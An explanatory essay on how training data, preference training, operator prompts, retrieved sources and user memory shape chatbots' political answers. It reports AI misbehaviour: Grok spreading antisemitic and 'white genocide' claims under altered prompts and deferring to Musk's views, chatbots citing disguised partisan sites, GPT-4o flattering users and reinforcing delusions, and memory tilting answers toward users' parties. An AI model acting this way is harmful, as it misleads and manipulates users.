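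Filters seem to have less effect on the balance between left and right. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared four pretraining collections, some heavily filtered and some lightly. On eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, the documents in all four leaned the same way, with an average correlation of 0.96. The strength of the lean differed clearly on only a few issues, chiefly foreign and economic policy.

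### Why prediction reproduces its sources

Pretraining minimises the average penalty for wrong predictions:

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*_θ(*w*_t | *w*_1, …, *w*_(t−1))

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, *w*_t for the piece of text in position *t*, and *N* for the number of pieces in the collection. The formula averages the negative-logarithm penalty over every prediction in the collection.

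Suppose that after the words "The bill would deport", writers in the collection continue with "illegal immigrants" 80% of the time and "undocumented immigrants" 20% of the time. If the model gives the first phrase probability *p* and the second 1 − *p*, the average penalty is −0.8 ln *p* − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*). The penalty is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.93 at *p* = 0.99. Its lowest value, 0.50, comes at *p* = 0.8, the share of writers who used the first phrase. A model that predicts as well as possible therefore repeats the habits of its sources in their original proportions, regardless of whether a phrase is fair or a claim is true.

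A language model learns views in the proportions in which they appear in its training text, which can differ widely from their proportions among the public. One person's hundred posts about immigration all count, while the views of people who never write about it are missing.

The probabilities also depend on the preceding words. If an opening reads like a trade-union newsletter, the most probable continuation is what such newsletters usually contain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for words that appear together unusually often on partisan sites. On right-leaning sites, "immigrant" often appears with "illegal" and "transgender" with "children", while on left-leaning sites they appear with "detention" and "rights" respectively. A model trained on both kinds of site learns both sets of associations, so a pretrained model can continue text in many worldviews rather than a single one. Its default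 is whichever its training text makes most likely in that context.

Johnson and colleagues observed this default in 2021, when OpenAI had done little post-training on GPT-3. They asked the model to summarise texts from several countries that expressed clear values. It presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, into an argument for controlling immigration, and a passage by the feminist philosopher Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice.

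Summaries of United Nations documents preserved more of the original values. Johnson and colleagues credit the consensus language diplomats use, though the large amount of UN prose probably in the training text may also matter. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, so their study shows that such shifts in values happened but can't establish how often.

Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested how pretraining data affects a model's political leanings in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or social-media posts from left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning sources, then gave each version a political questionnaire. The models generally moved towards the politics of the text, though usually only a little.

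The extra text also changed how well the models recognised hate speech. Versions with left-leaning text were better at recognising it against groups such as black people, and versions with right-leaning text were better at recognising it against groups such as white people and men. Because the versions differed only in the added text, the text must have caused these differences. But adding partisan text at the end of training isn't the same as having a slight imbalance throughout the training data, and these models were tiny by today's standards.

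### Who writes and rates the answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers. The loss is the same as before, but it is computed only on the words of the answer. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that the examples may come from human annotators or from another model. If every example about abortion sets out two positions, the trained model will tend to do the same.

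The next step, preference training, uses comparisons between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the about 40 contractors OpenAI hired as raters. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. OpenAI did not try to make the group representative of any public, and it screened applicants partly by how closely their judgements matched those of its own researchers.

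The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Anthropic's researchers, in the same year, mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Detailed instructions give the company more say over the model's values because raters rely less on their own judgment.

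Neither approach separates a rater's politics from her taste in prose. Suppose one answer about rent control is clear, courteous and supportive of the policy, while the other is muddled and opposes it. A rater who picks the first may have no view on rent control, but the training software receives only her choice, so it makes clarity, courtesy and support for rent control all more likely.

Volunteers also supply comparisons on public sites, where they ask two chatbots the same question and vote for the better reply. *Whose Facts Count?* examined 600 conversations from one such source and found that 76.3% were in English. Chinese, the language of about 19% of internet users, accounted for 1.8%, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. A company that tunes its model to win these votes is serving what the paper calls "English-speaking early adopters".

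Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value Drifts* that many widely used preference datasets consist of machine-written answers that another model has scored. The scoring model's values then pass to the model trained on this data without any person having considered them.

### How a 70% majority can become near-unanimity

Suppose raters compare two equally well-written answers about rent control. Answer A supports it, answer B opposes it, and 70% of raters prefer A. Developers commonly turn such votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward *r*, and that

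P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Setting the left side to 0.7 and solving gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or ln(7/3), which is about 0.85.

The software then adjusts the model to earn a high reward while charging a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. At the best trade-off, the reward of every answer satisfies

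*r* = β ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to the question, so it disappears when one subtracts B's equation from A's. What remains is a simple rule:

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(gap/β)

If the model was equally likely to give either answer, the old odds are 1. At β = 1, the new odds are 7/3, so the model gives A 70% of the time, matching its raters. At β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger and the odds are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784 to 1, so the model gives A 99.98% of the time. The table shows how often the model gives A in this case and two others.

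| β | 70% of raters prefer A, model starts at 50% | 55% prefer A, model starts at 50% | 70% prefer A, model starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 73% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 88% | 99.8% |

Three in ten raters preferred answer B, yet at β = 0.1 users would see it about once in 4,800 answers. No rater voted to make B this rare; it happens because training rewards the higher-scoring answer every time, and a low β only weakly penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior.

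The middle column matters most for the choice of raters. If the public is evenly split on rent control but 55% of the raters support it, the model supports it in 88% of its answers. A company could get a pool like that by accident if it hired from one city or one age group.

The same arithmetic can also produce balanced answers. If raters mostly prefer answers that explain both sides to answers that take one, preference training will make two-sided answers nearly universal. The training amplifies whatever most raters prefer, and the instructions raters receive can change their preferences.

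The formula describes a finished training process with perfectly measured rewards, so real training can depart from its predictions. Bhatia and colleagues varied β in two training methods, PPO and DPO. A smaller β let the model's stances move further under PPO, as the formula predicts, but they report the reverse for DPO. One possible reason is that β also scales the first adjustments in DPO, so a short run with a small β may stop long before it reaches the result in the table.

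### Following opinions through post-training

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues gave nine models about 1,500 questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models with only pretraining gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of models also trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people.

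The answers also became more uniform. One of OpenAI's models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, although every large group of Americans was divided about him. The odds rule would produce this result from a much smaller majority, but OpenAI had not published enough about the training for anyone to confirm the cause.

Bhatia and colleagues could observe post-training as it happened because they did it themselves. They trained four open pretrained models and saved copies at intervals. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, five times per question, and another model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

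Most of the change in values happened during supervised fine-tuning, and early in it. One model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, mostly in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, hardly became more neutral but supported immigration 15 percentage points more often. These results match the training data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. So developers who picked WildChat only to teach a model to follow instructions would also have copied OpenAI's earlier decisions about when to stay neutral.

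Preference training on popular public datasets changed less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which slightly understates it, because one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. But their explanation for the generally small effect is convincing. In these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in length or tone but express much the same values, so the reward gap on values is close to zero and the odds hardly change.

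Researchers prompted a model to write 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, direct preference optimisation (DPO) made one model 53 points more likely to support immigration. Reversing the labels moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises departures from the starting model, barely changed it in either direction.

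Bhatia and colleagues report that *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues, found a similar pattern in how Google's model handles safety. Fine-tuning on examples thus looks more important than people assumed when Santurkar and colleagues wrote. Their finding that post-training changes a model's opinions still stands, but human raters may be less responsible for the change than the people who write the examples.

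### The case that the lean is already in the data

Ceron and colleagues reached a different conclusion by examining the training text itself. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six collections and had two language models sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six collections.

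| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

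Any slant in the language model used to classify the texts is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance. On news articles that people had labelled, the model missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, so it may have understated the leftward lean. A separate count by news outlet, which used no classifier, showed the same imbalance in the pretraining collections where such a count was possible.

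Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each worded 72 ways. The models showed their strongest leanings on the same issues as the documents, with an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 after pretraining and rose to 0.96 after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the match between data and model is largely in place before post-training begins.

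The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only eight issues. They also ignore how strong the stances are, so a model that doubled the strength of every stance during post-training would get the same score. And because all the collections lean in the same direction, a model's answers would correlate well with almost any of them, even those it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues say the figures do not establish a cause.

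### Whether post-training can correct the data

The usual reply to Bender and colleagues is that post-training can correct what the data introduced. Fisher and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that neutrality is not technically achievable at present, partly because the text and the raters are slanted. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments partly support the view that post-training can correct the model. Developers can make a model's answers much more neutral by writing neutral examples, and can move its stances by dozens of points by building pairs with a real contrast in values.

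In practice, developers may strengthen a model's political lean rather than correct it. OLMo 3's post-training data contains less political content than its pretraining data, but that smaller share is more one-sided, with few right-leaning examples that might offset the lean.

Fine-tuning also corrects a model's stances better than it fills gaps in its knowledge. It can stop a model from taking the American side in an argument about guns, because the pretraining text contains plenty of other views. It can't do much for someone who asks about a land dispute in Malawi if that text contains few accounts of the dispute. In such cases, Bender and colleagues' objection holds, and the remedy is to collect more text. Common Crawl has begun asking speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites for it to copy.

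### Why studies disagree about which stage causes political slant

Much of the disagreement arises because pretrained models have only learned to continue text, so they answer questionnaires badly. Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia, which had no post-training, gave so many invalid answers that the correlation between its answers and its training data was not significant. When fine-tuning teaches a model to answer properly, a lean that was already there becomes measurable, and a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning will make the lean look like a result of fine-tuning.

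A model's support for a topic can also be mistaken for a left-wing leaning. A model trained on agreeable examples will tend to endorse whatever the question proposes, so it would look progressive if asked about immigration and action on climate change, and conservative if asked about border controls and tax cuts. Ceron and colleagues guarded against this by including negated and reversed statements. Bhatia and colleagues used real questions from people, which is more realistic but makes it harder to tell agreeableness from political leaning.

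The studies also differed in their models and training material. Santurkar and colleagues tested commercial models whose post-training data was secret, while Bhatia and colleagues used two public datasets that produced quite different results from the same starting point. Post-training has no single effect, because the result depends on which examples and comparisons a developer uses.

Most plausibly, pretraining supplies a range of views with a modest lean, and fine-tuning then determines which of them a model expresses by default and how firmly. A proper test would train the same large model twice from scratch, on text collections with opposite political leans, and then fine-tune both versions identically. If both ended up with the same opinions, fine-tuning would be the stage that matters. Feng and colleagues did something close to the first half of this test on small models, but the full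 version would be expensive, and the companies that could most easily afford it publish little about their training data.

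## How ranking, instructions, sources and memory shape an answer

A trained language model can answer a question about rent control in many ways. The answer a user reads depends partly on the pages a ranker puts first, the operator's instructions, the sources the software fetches and the information the chatbot has stored about the user. A company can change any of these quickly and cheaply without retraining the model, and users usually can't tell that it has.

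### Links as votes

PageRank, the formula on which Sergey Brin and Larry Page built Google in the late 1990s, treats each link to a page as a vote for it. A vote counts for more when it comes from a page with a high score, and for less when that page links to many others. In its usual form, the score of a page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

*N* is the number of pages in the collection, *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. The constant *d* is normally 0.85. If someone surfed forever, following a random link 85% of the time and jumping to a random page the other 15%, a page's score would be the share of time they spent on it. Each score depends on the others, so the software starts every page with the same score and recalculates until the scores settle.

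Suppose a collection has six pages about rent control: three residents' blogs, a newspaper, a tenants' union and a landlords' association. Each blog links to the newspaper and the union. The union and the association both link to the newspaper, which links only to the association.

| Page | Pages linking to it | Score | Score if the newspaper also links to the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 5 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
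| Landlords' association | 1 | 0.412 | 0.219 |
| Tenants' union | 3 | 0.057 | 0.251 |
| Each blog | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The landlords have one link and the union has three, but the landlords score seven times as high because their link comes from the newspaper, which everyone else links to. If the newspaper also linked to the union, the union would score higher than the landlords. A real newspaper links to thousands of pages, so each of its links is worth much less, but the formula still gives an editor far more influence than a blogger. The media scholar Diaz, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found the sites of large, famous technology companies such as Amazon and eBay near the top of PageRank's scale and millions of ordinary pages near the bottom.

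Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum had warned of this in 2000. They argued that search engines systematically leave out some types of site and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and that this would narrow what the web could do for society. Safiya Umoja Noble supplied the best-known example in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). When she searched Google for "black girls" in 2011, pornography dominated the first page of results. Noble blamed both racism in society and Google's commercial interests. Pornography companies had money to spend on improving their rankings, and no comparable industry worked on behalf of black girls.

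Noble reports that by August 2012, after Google had updated its ranking software, pornography no longer came first for "black girls", though it still did for similar searches about Latina and Asian girls. Search engines also no longer rely on the hidden keywords that site owners once used to attract traffic. They give more weight to what people are looking for when they type a query, and links are now one signal among many. But website owners still compete for the top places, and people with money or technical skill still have an advantage.

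### Grok's changing instructions

The clearest record of an operator's instructions changing political answers comes from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added it without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

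In May, Grok began replying to questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, for which there is no evidence. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, the company said the change "violated xAI's internal policies and core values" and promised to publish its system prompts.

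The July changes were more deliberate. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and xAI gave it new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and named Adolf Hitler as the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate".

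xAI apologised and explained that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior* adds that, by xAI's account, these instructions led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The explanation is plausible as far as it goes. But the wording xAI blamed included the line about political incorrectness, which was also in the prompt it had chosen to publish days earlier, and within a week the company had restored a prompt with similar wording.

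The *New York Times* tested how much the prompts mattered by repeatedly asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had previously given it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that, with the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July prompt it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

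By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the *Times* passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). So a line in a prompt can shift many answers at once, but not all in the same political direction.

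A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This comparison is the best evidence that the prompt, and not only the training, produced the lean in Grok's answers on X. It can't establish anyone's motives, though Musk has sometimes made his clear. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his concerns.

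Musk's opinions also reached Grok in a way that nobody seems to have planned. xAI found that when users asked Grok 4, "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The programmer Simon Willison found the instruction that xAI added in response, which requires answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

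Musk and xAI have continued to market Grok on its politics. In March 2026, they promoted a new version as less "politically correct" than its rivals, as Miller (2026) reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. In October, Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked Grok for recommendations in nearly 500 election contests, and it chose the Republican in 92% of them. *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (Begeek, 2026) reports that the researchers also found extra instructions, invisible to users, in some of Grok's requests. If so, the prompt that xAI publishes may not include all of Grok's instructions.

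When the researchers turned off Grok's web access, it refused to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases. The sample is small, and the refusals don't show which way the model would have leaned. But the result suggests that much of the 92% came from what Grok found when it searched, including the conservative sources it often relied on.

### Partisan sites that pose as local news

Before the 2026 midterm elections, political groups set up websites that look like local newspapers and promote one party. Journalists call them "pink slime" sites, after a cheap meat filler. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes two from Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media ran the *Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation ran the *Alaska Navigator*, though neither title reveals the site's political backing.

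NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audited how often chatbots cite partisan sites. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* magazine on 25 September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the article at length. The analysts picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, wrote questions about candidates and issues that the sites had recently covered, and put them to seven chatbots. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

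The published percentages work out at 24 answers for each chatbot:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave so few answers that the order in the middle of the table means little, and only two answers separate Claude from Gemini. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is harder to attribute to chance. Grok's figure is low, but its responses to requests for recommendations a month later show that a clean list of citations is little evidence of balance.

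The 48.2% is a fair estimate of the risk that a chatbot will rely on disguised sites when someone asks about a minor candidate or a local dispute that few real newspapers have covered. Voters are least likely to spot a slant in answers to those questions. The figure doesn't apply to election questions in general, because NewsGuard wrote its questions about stories that the disguised sites had covered. A question about who controls the Senate, for example, would have hundreds of established sources.

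NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown points out that *Politico* did not independently replicate the audit before publishing it. But a separate investigation for the American broadcaster NPR found much the same problem. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat Sean McCann with the "most detailed published affordability plan", citing the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

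The *Beacon* is one of ten such sites that each promote a single Democrat in a close race for the House of Representatives. The ten are part of a larger group of 37. Huo couldn't find out who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied any involvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half the answers in NPR's test.

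Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. Google's two decades of fighting spam may have helped. A new site that no one links to scores badly on measures like PageRank, but a chatbot searching for a candidate's affordability plan may use a page because it closely matches the question. Whatever the cause, the difference between the companies suggests that a developer can keep such pages out of its answers.

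In the NewsGuard audit, the chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts attributed this more to how often the progressive sites published than to any bias in the chatbots. If they are right, a chatbot that chooses sources for neutral reasons, such as how well they fit the question, will still favour the side that publishes more. Any campaign with enough money can gain that advantage by publishing more.

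NewsGuard reported in 2025 that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was spreading falsehoods across the web to influence chatbots' answers rather than to sway readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told Huo that campaigns will naturally try to get their message into AI answers, but that pretending to be a news outlet is deceptive. A chatbot makes the deception more effective when it repeats a campaign's claims in its own neutral-sounding prose.

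### What a chatbot remembers about the user

Search engines adjusted results to individual users long before chatbots did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search for "eagles", which might bring a birdwatcher to the Audubon Society, a sports fan in Philadelphia to the city's football team and a third person to the rock band. ChatGPT's memory gives it far more information about a user, even if the user never asked it to remember anything.

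Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested whether this changes political answers. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterms, its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics in a survey that the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to support if the cost of living matters most.

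The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the difference between the two answers without memory shows how much variation to expect by chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) without being told whether ChatGPT had used its memory. A constant partisan lean in these models would have little effect on the results, because the researchers compared answers to the same question from the same account.

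With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The gap in slant between personalised and unpersonalised answers was also 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two unpersonalised answers. The researchers put the second figure at roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The first is a little less, equivalent to one answer in twelve moving one point towards the user's party. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random answer with memory would favour the user's side more than a random answer without it about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if memory made no difference.

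No reader would notice such a shift in one answer. Only 2 of 576 answers contained an outright voting recommendation. The sources and tone hardly changed, and the researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

These results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. The evidence that memory affects slant is strong (p < 0.001, meaning that chance would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tries). The evidence that it moves answers towards the user's party is weaker (p < 0.05). Even with memory off, a model can often see the user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison may understate the total effect of personalisation. The audit didn't measure the effect on readers, and nobody yet knows whether a tilt this small changes anyone's mind.

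### Why tests through developer access miss these layers

Most researchers test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send questions straight to a model. This is cheap and fast, but it leaves out much of what surrounds the model in a consumer product. By default, an API request includes no system prompt from the chatbot's operator and no memory of the user. Web search, if the researcher switches it on, may not work as it does in the product.

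Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half through ChatGPT's own interface. Another model played a user who held conspiratorial or delusional beliefs. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions they used exist to let researchers evaluate the chatbot's behaviour. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as through the interface. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often through the interface. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which behaved somewhat worse in the interface.

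Tests through the API can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on the same prompts through the API. By October the ratio had reversed under the same model name. Kirgis and colleagues studied delusions, not politics, and used few conversations, so their figures can't be used to estimate the size or direction of any political difference. But voters who use a chatbot reach the model through the same layers.

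Adding the operator's prompt to an API test doesn't make its results match the chatbot's. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran nine standard tests on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbot interface. For five of the systems, the researchers added publicly circulated copies of the companies' prompts to the API tests. The API's answers then varied from run to run about as much as the interface's, but the typical accuracy gap, in either direction, shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date.

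One of the nine tests measures social bias, and on it two of OpenAI's models changed places between the API and ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 scored higher through the API, with 92.8% to GPT-5.3's 91.5%, but GPT-5.3 scored higher in ChatGPT, with 93.9% to 90.8%. Someone who used the API results to choose the less biased model for ChatGPT's users would have chosen the wrong one. Wang and colleagues had switched off memory and web search where they could, so these gaps appeared even without two of the layers most likely to affect political answers. They couldn't identify the cause or rule out that the companies serve slightly different models through the two channels.

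The choice of sources probably matters most for political questions. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier research found ChatGPT's interface and the API differ in which sources they select and how varied those sources are. The *Times* study of Grok changed the prompts while keeping the questions the same, so its results are good evidence of what the prompts did. They are weaker evidence of exactly what users on X saw, because the study used the API.

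The Princeton method avoids these problems by asking the questions from real accounts. But it is slow and expensive, and it depends on volunteers who let researchers see the answers they receive. Companies' terms of service may also restrict automated questioning. API tests remain useful for comparing models under controlled conditions, but they can't establish that a product is neutral.

### Can an answer fitted to its reader be neutral?

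E. Goldman, who defends search engines' editorial control, thought personalisation would make many complaints about bias obsolete. If users get different first results, no site ranks first for everyone, and the other sites have less reason to feel excluded. In the rent-control example, tenants might see the union first and landlords might see the association first, so neither group could complain that the engine had ranked its side too low.

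But that arrangement is fair to the two organisations and less fair to their readers, who each get a one-sided list and have no way of knowing it. It also weakens the argument from trust, because two neighbours who ask the same chatbot about the same Senate race no longer share a source. And if Mill was right that people most need to hear the views they don't already hold, even a small shift towards the user's own party is in the wrong direction.

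Personalised slant is also easy to miss because, as in the tram example, opposite slants cancel out in an average. An auditor who combined equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users could find no slant, even if each group received answers slanted toward its own party.

A chatbot still need not treat every user alike. A nurse who asks about a health bill has good reason to want the parts about hospital staffing, and a farmer may care more about rural clinics. Tailoring makes an answer more relevant, but it can also produce a partisan pattern by accident, since farmers and nurses vote differently on average. This may explain some of the shift that the Princeton researchers measured.

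It is useful to distinguish adapting an answer to what a person needs to know from adapting it to what she already believes. An auditor could check for the second by giving a chatbot two invented users with the same job, home town and question but opposite political histories. Suppose both are nurses asking about staffing rules, and one votes Republican and the other Democratic. If both receive the same account of the rules, with the same objections to them, the answer is personal and still neutral between the parties.

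## Whose worldview the systems express

A chatbot could give a Republican nurse and a Democratic nurse the same account of staffing rules, and that account could still reflect an American worldview. A nurse in Jakarta might notice assumptions in it that neither of them would. Those assumptions could come from the people who write most of the text online, the company that built the model, that company's country, or the language of the question. All four probably contribute, but each explanation implies different results when researchers vary one factor and hold the others fixed.

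| Possible source of the worldview | What researchers should find if it matters most |
|---|---|
| The people who write most online | Models from different companies and countries lean the same way |
| The company | Models from one country differ, even in the same language |
| The company's country | Models from different countries differ, even in the same language |
| The language of the question | One model answers differently in different languages |

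### Surveys that place models among countries

The argument that language models express the worldview of the people who write most online rests mainly on surveys. Researchers ask a model questions from international opinion polls and see which countries' people answer most like it. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues did this with a model built at Anthropic in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Its default answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues compared models with people on psychological tests. The models most closely matched people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, according to Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026).

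Tao and colleagues published the best-known comparison in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They asked five OpenAI models ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, God, abortion and national pride, and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries. All five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

"Near" refers to a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces the ten answers to two scores. The horizontal score, *x*, runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and taking part in public life. The vertical score, *y*, runs from traditional values to secular ones. The distance between a model and a country is the length of the straight line between their points:

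distance = √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²)

Suppose a model is at (0.5, 0.2), an invented country called Southland is at (0.5, −0.5), and another called Northland is at (3.5, 1.0). The model is 0.7 units from Southland and √(3² + 0.8²), or about 3.1, from Northland, so its values look more like Southland's.

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the study in 2026 with twelve models from American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, four of them Chinese, all fell in the self-expression half. On these questions, a model's company or country is a poor guide to its position. OpenAI's GPT-4o was only 0.5 units from Yi-6B, a Chinese model, but about 3 units from GPT-4o mini, also made by OpenAI.

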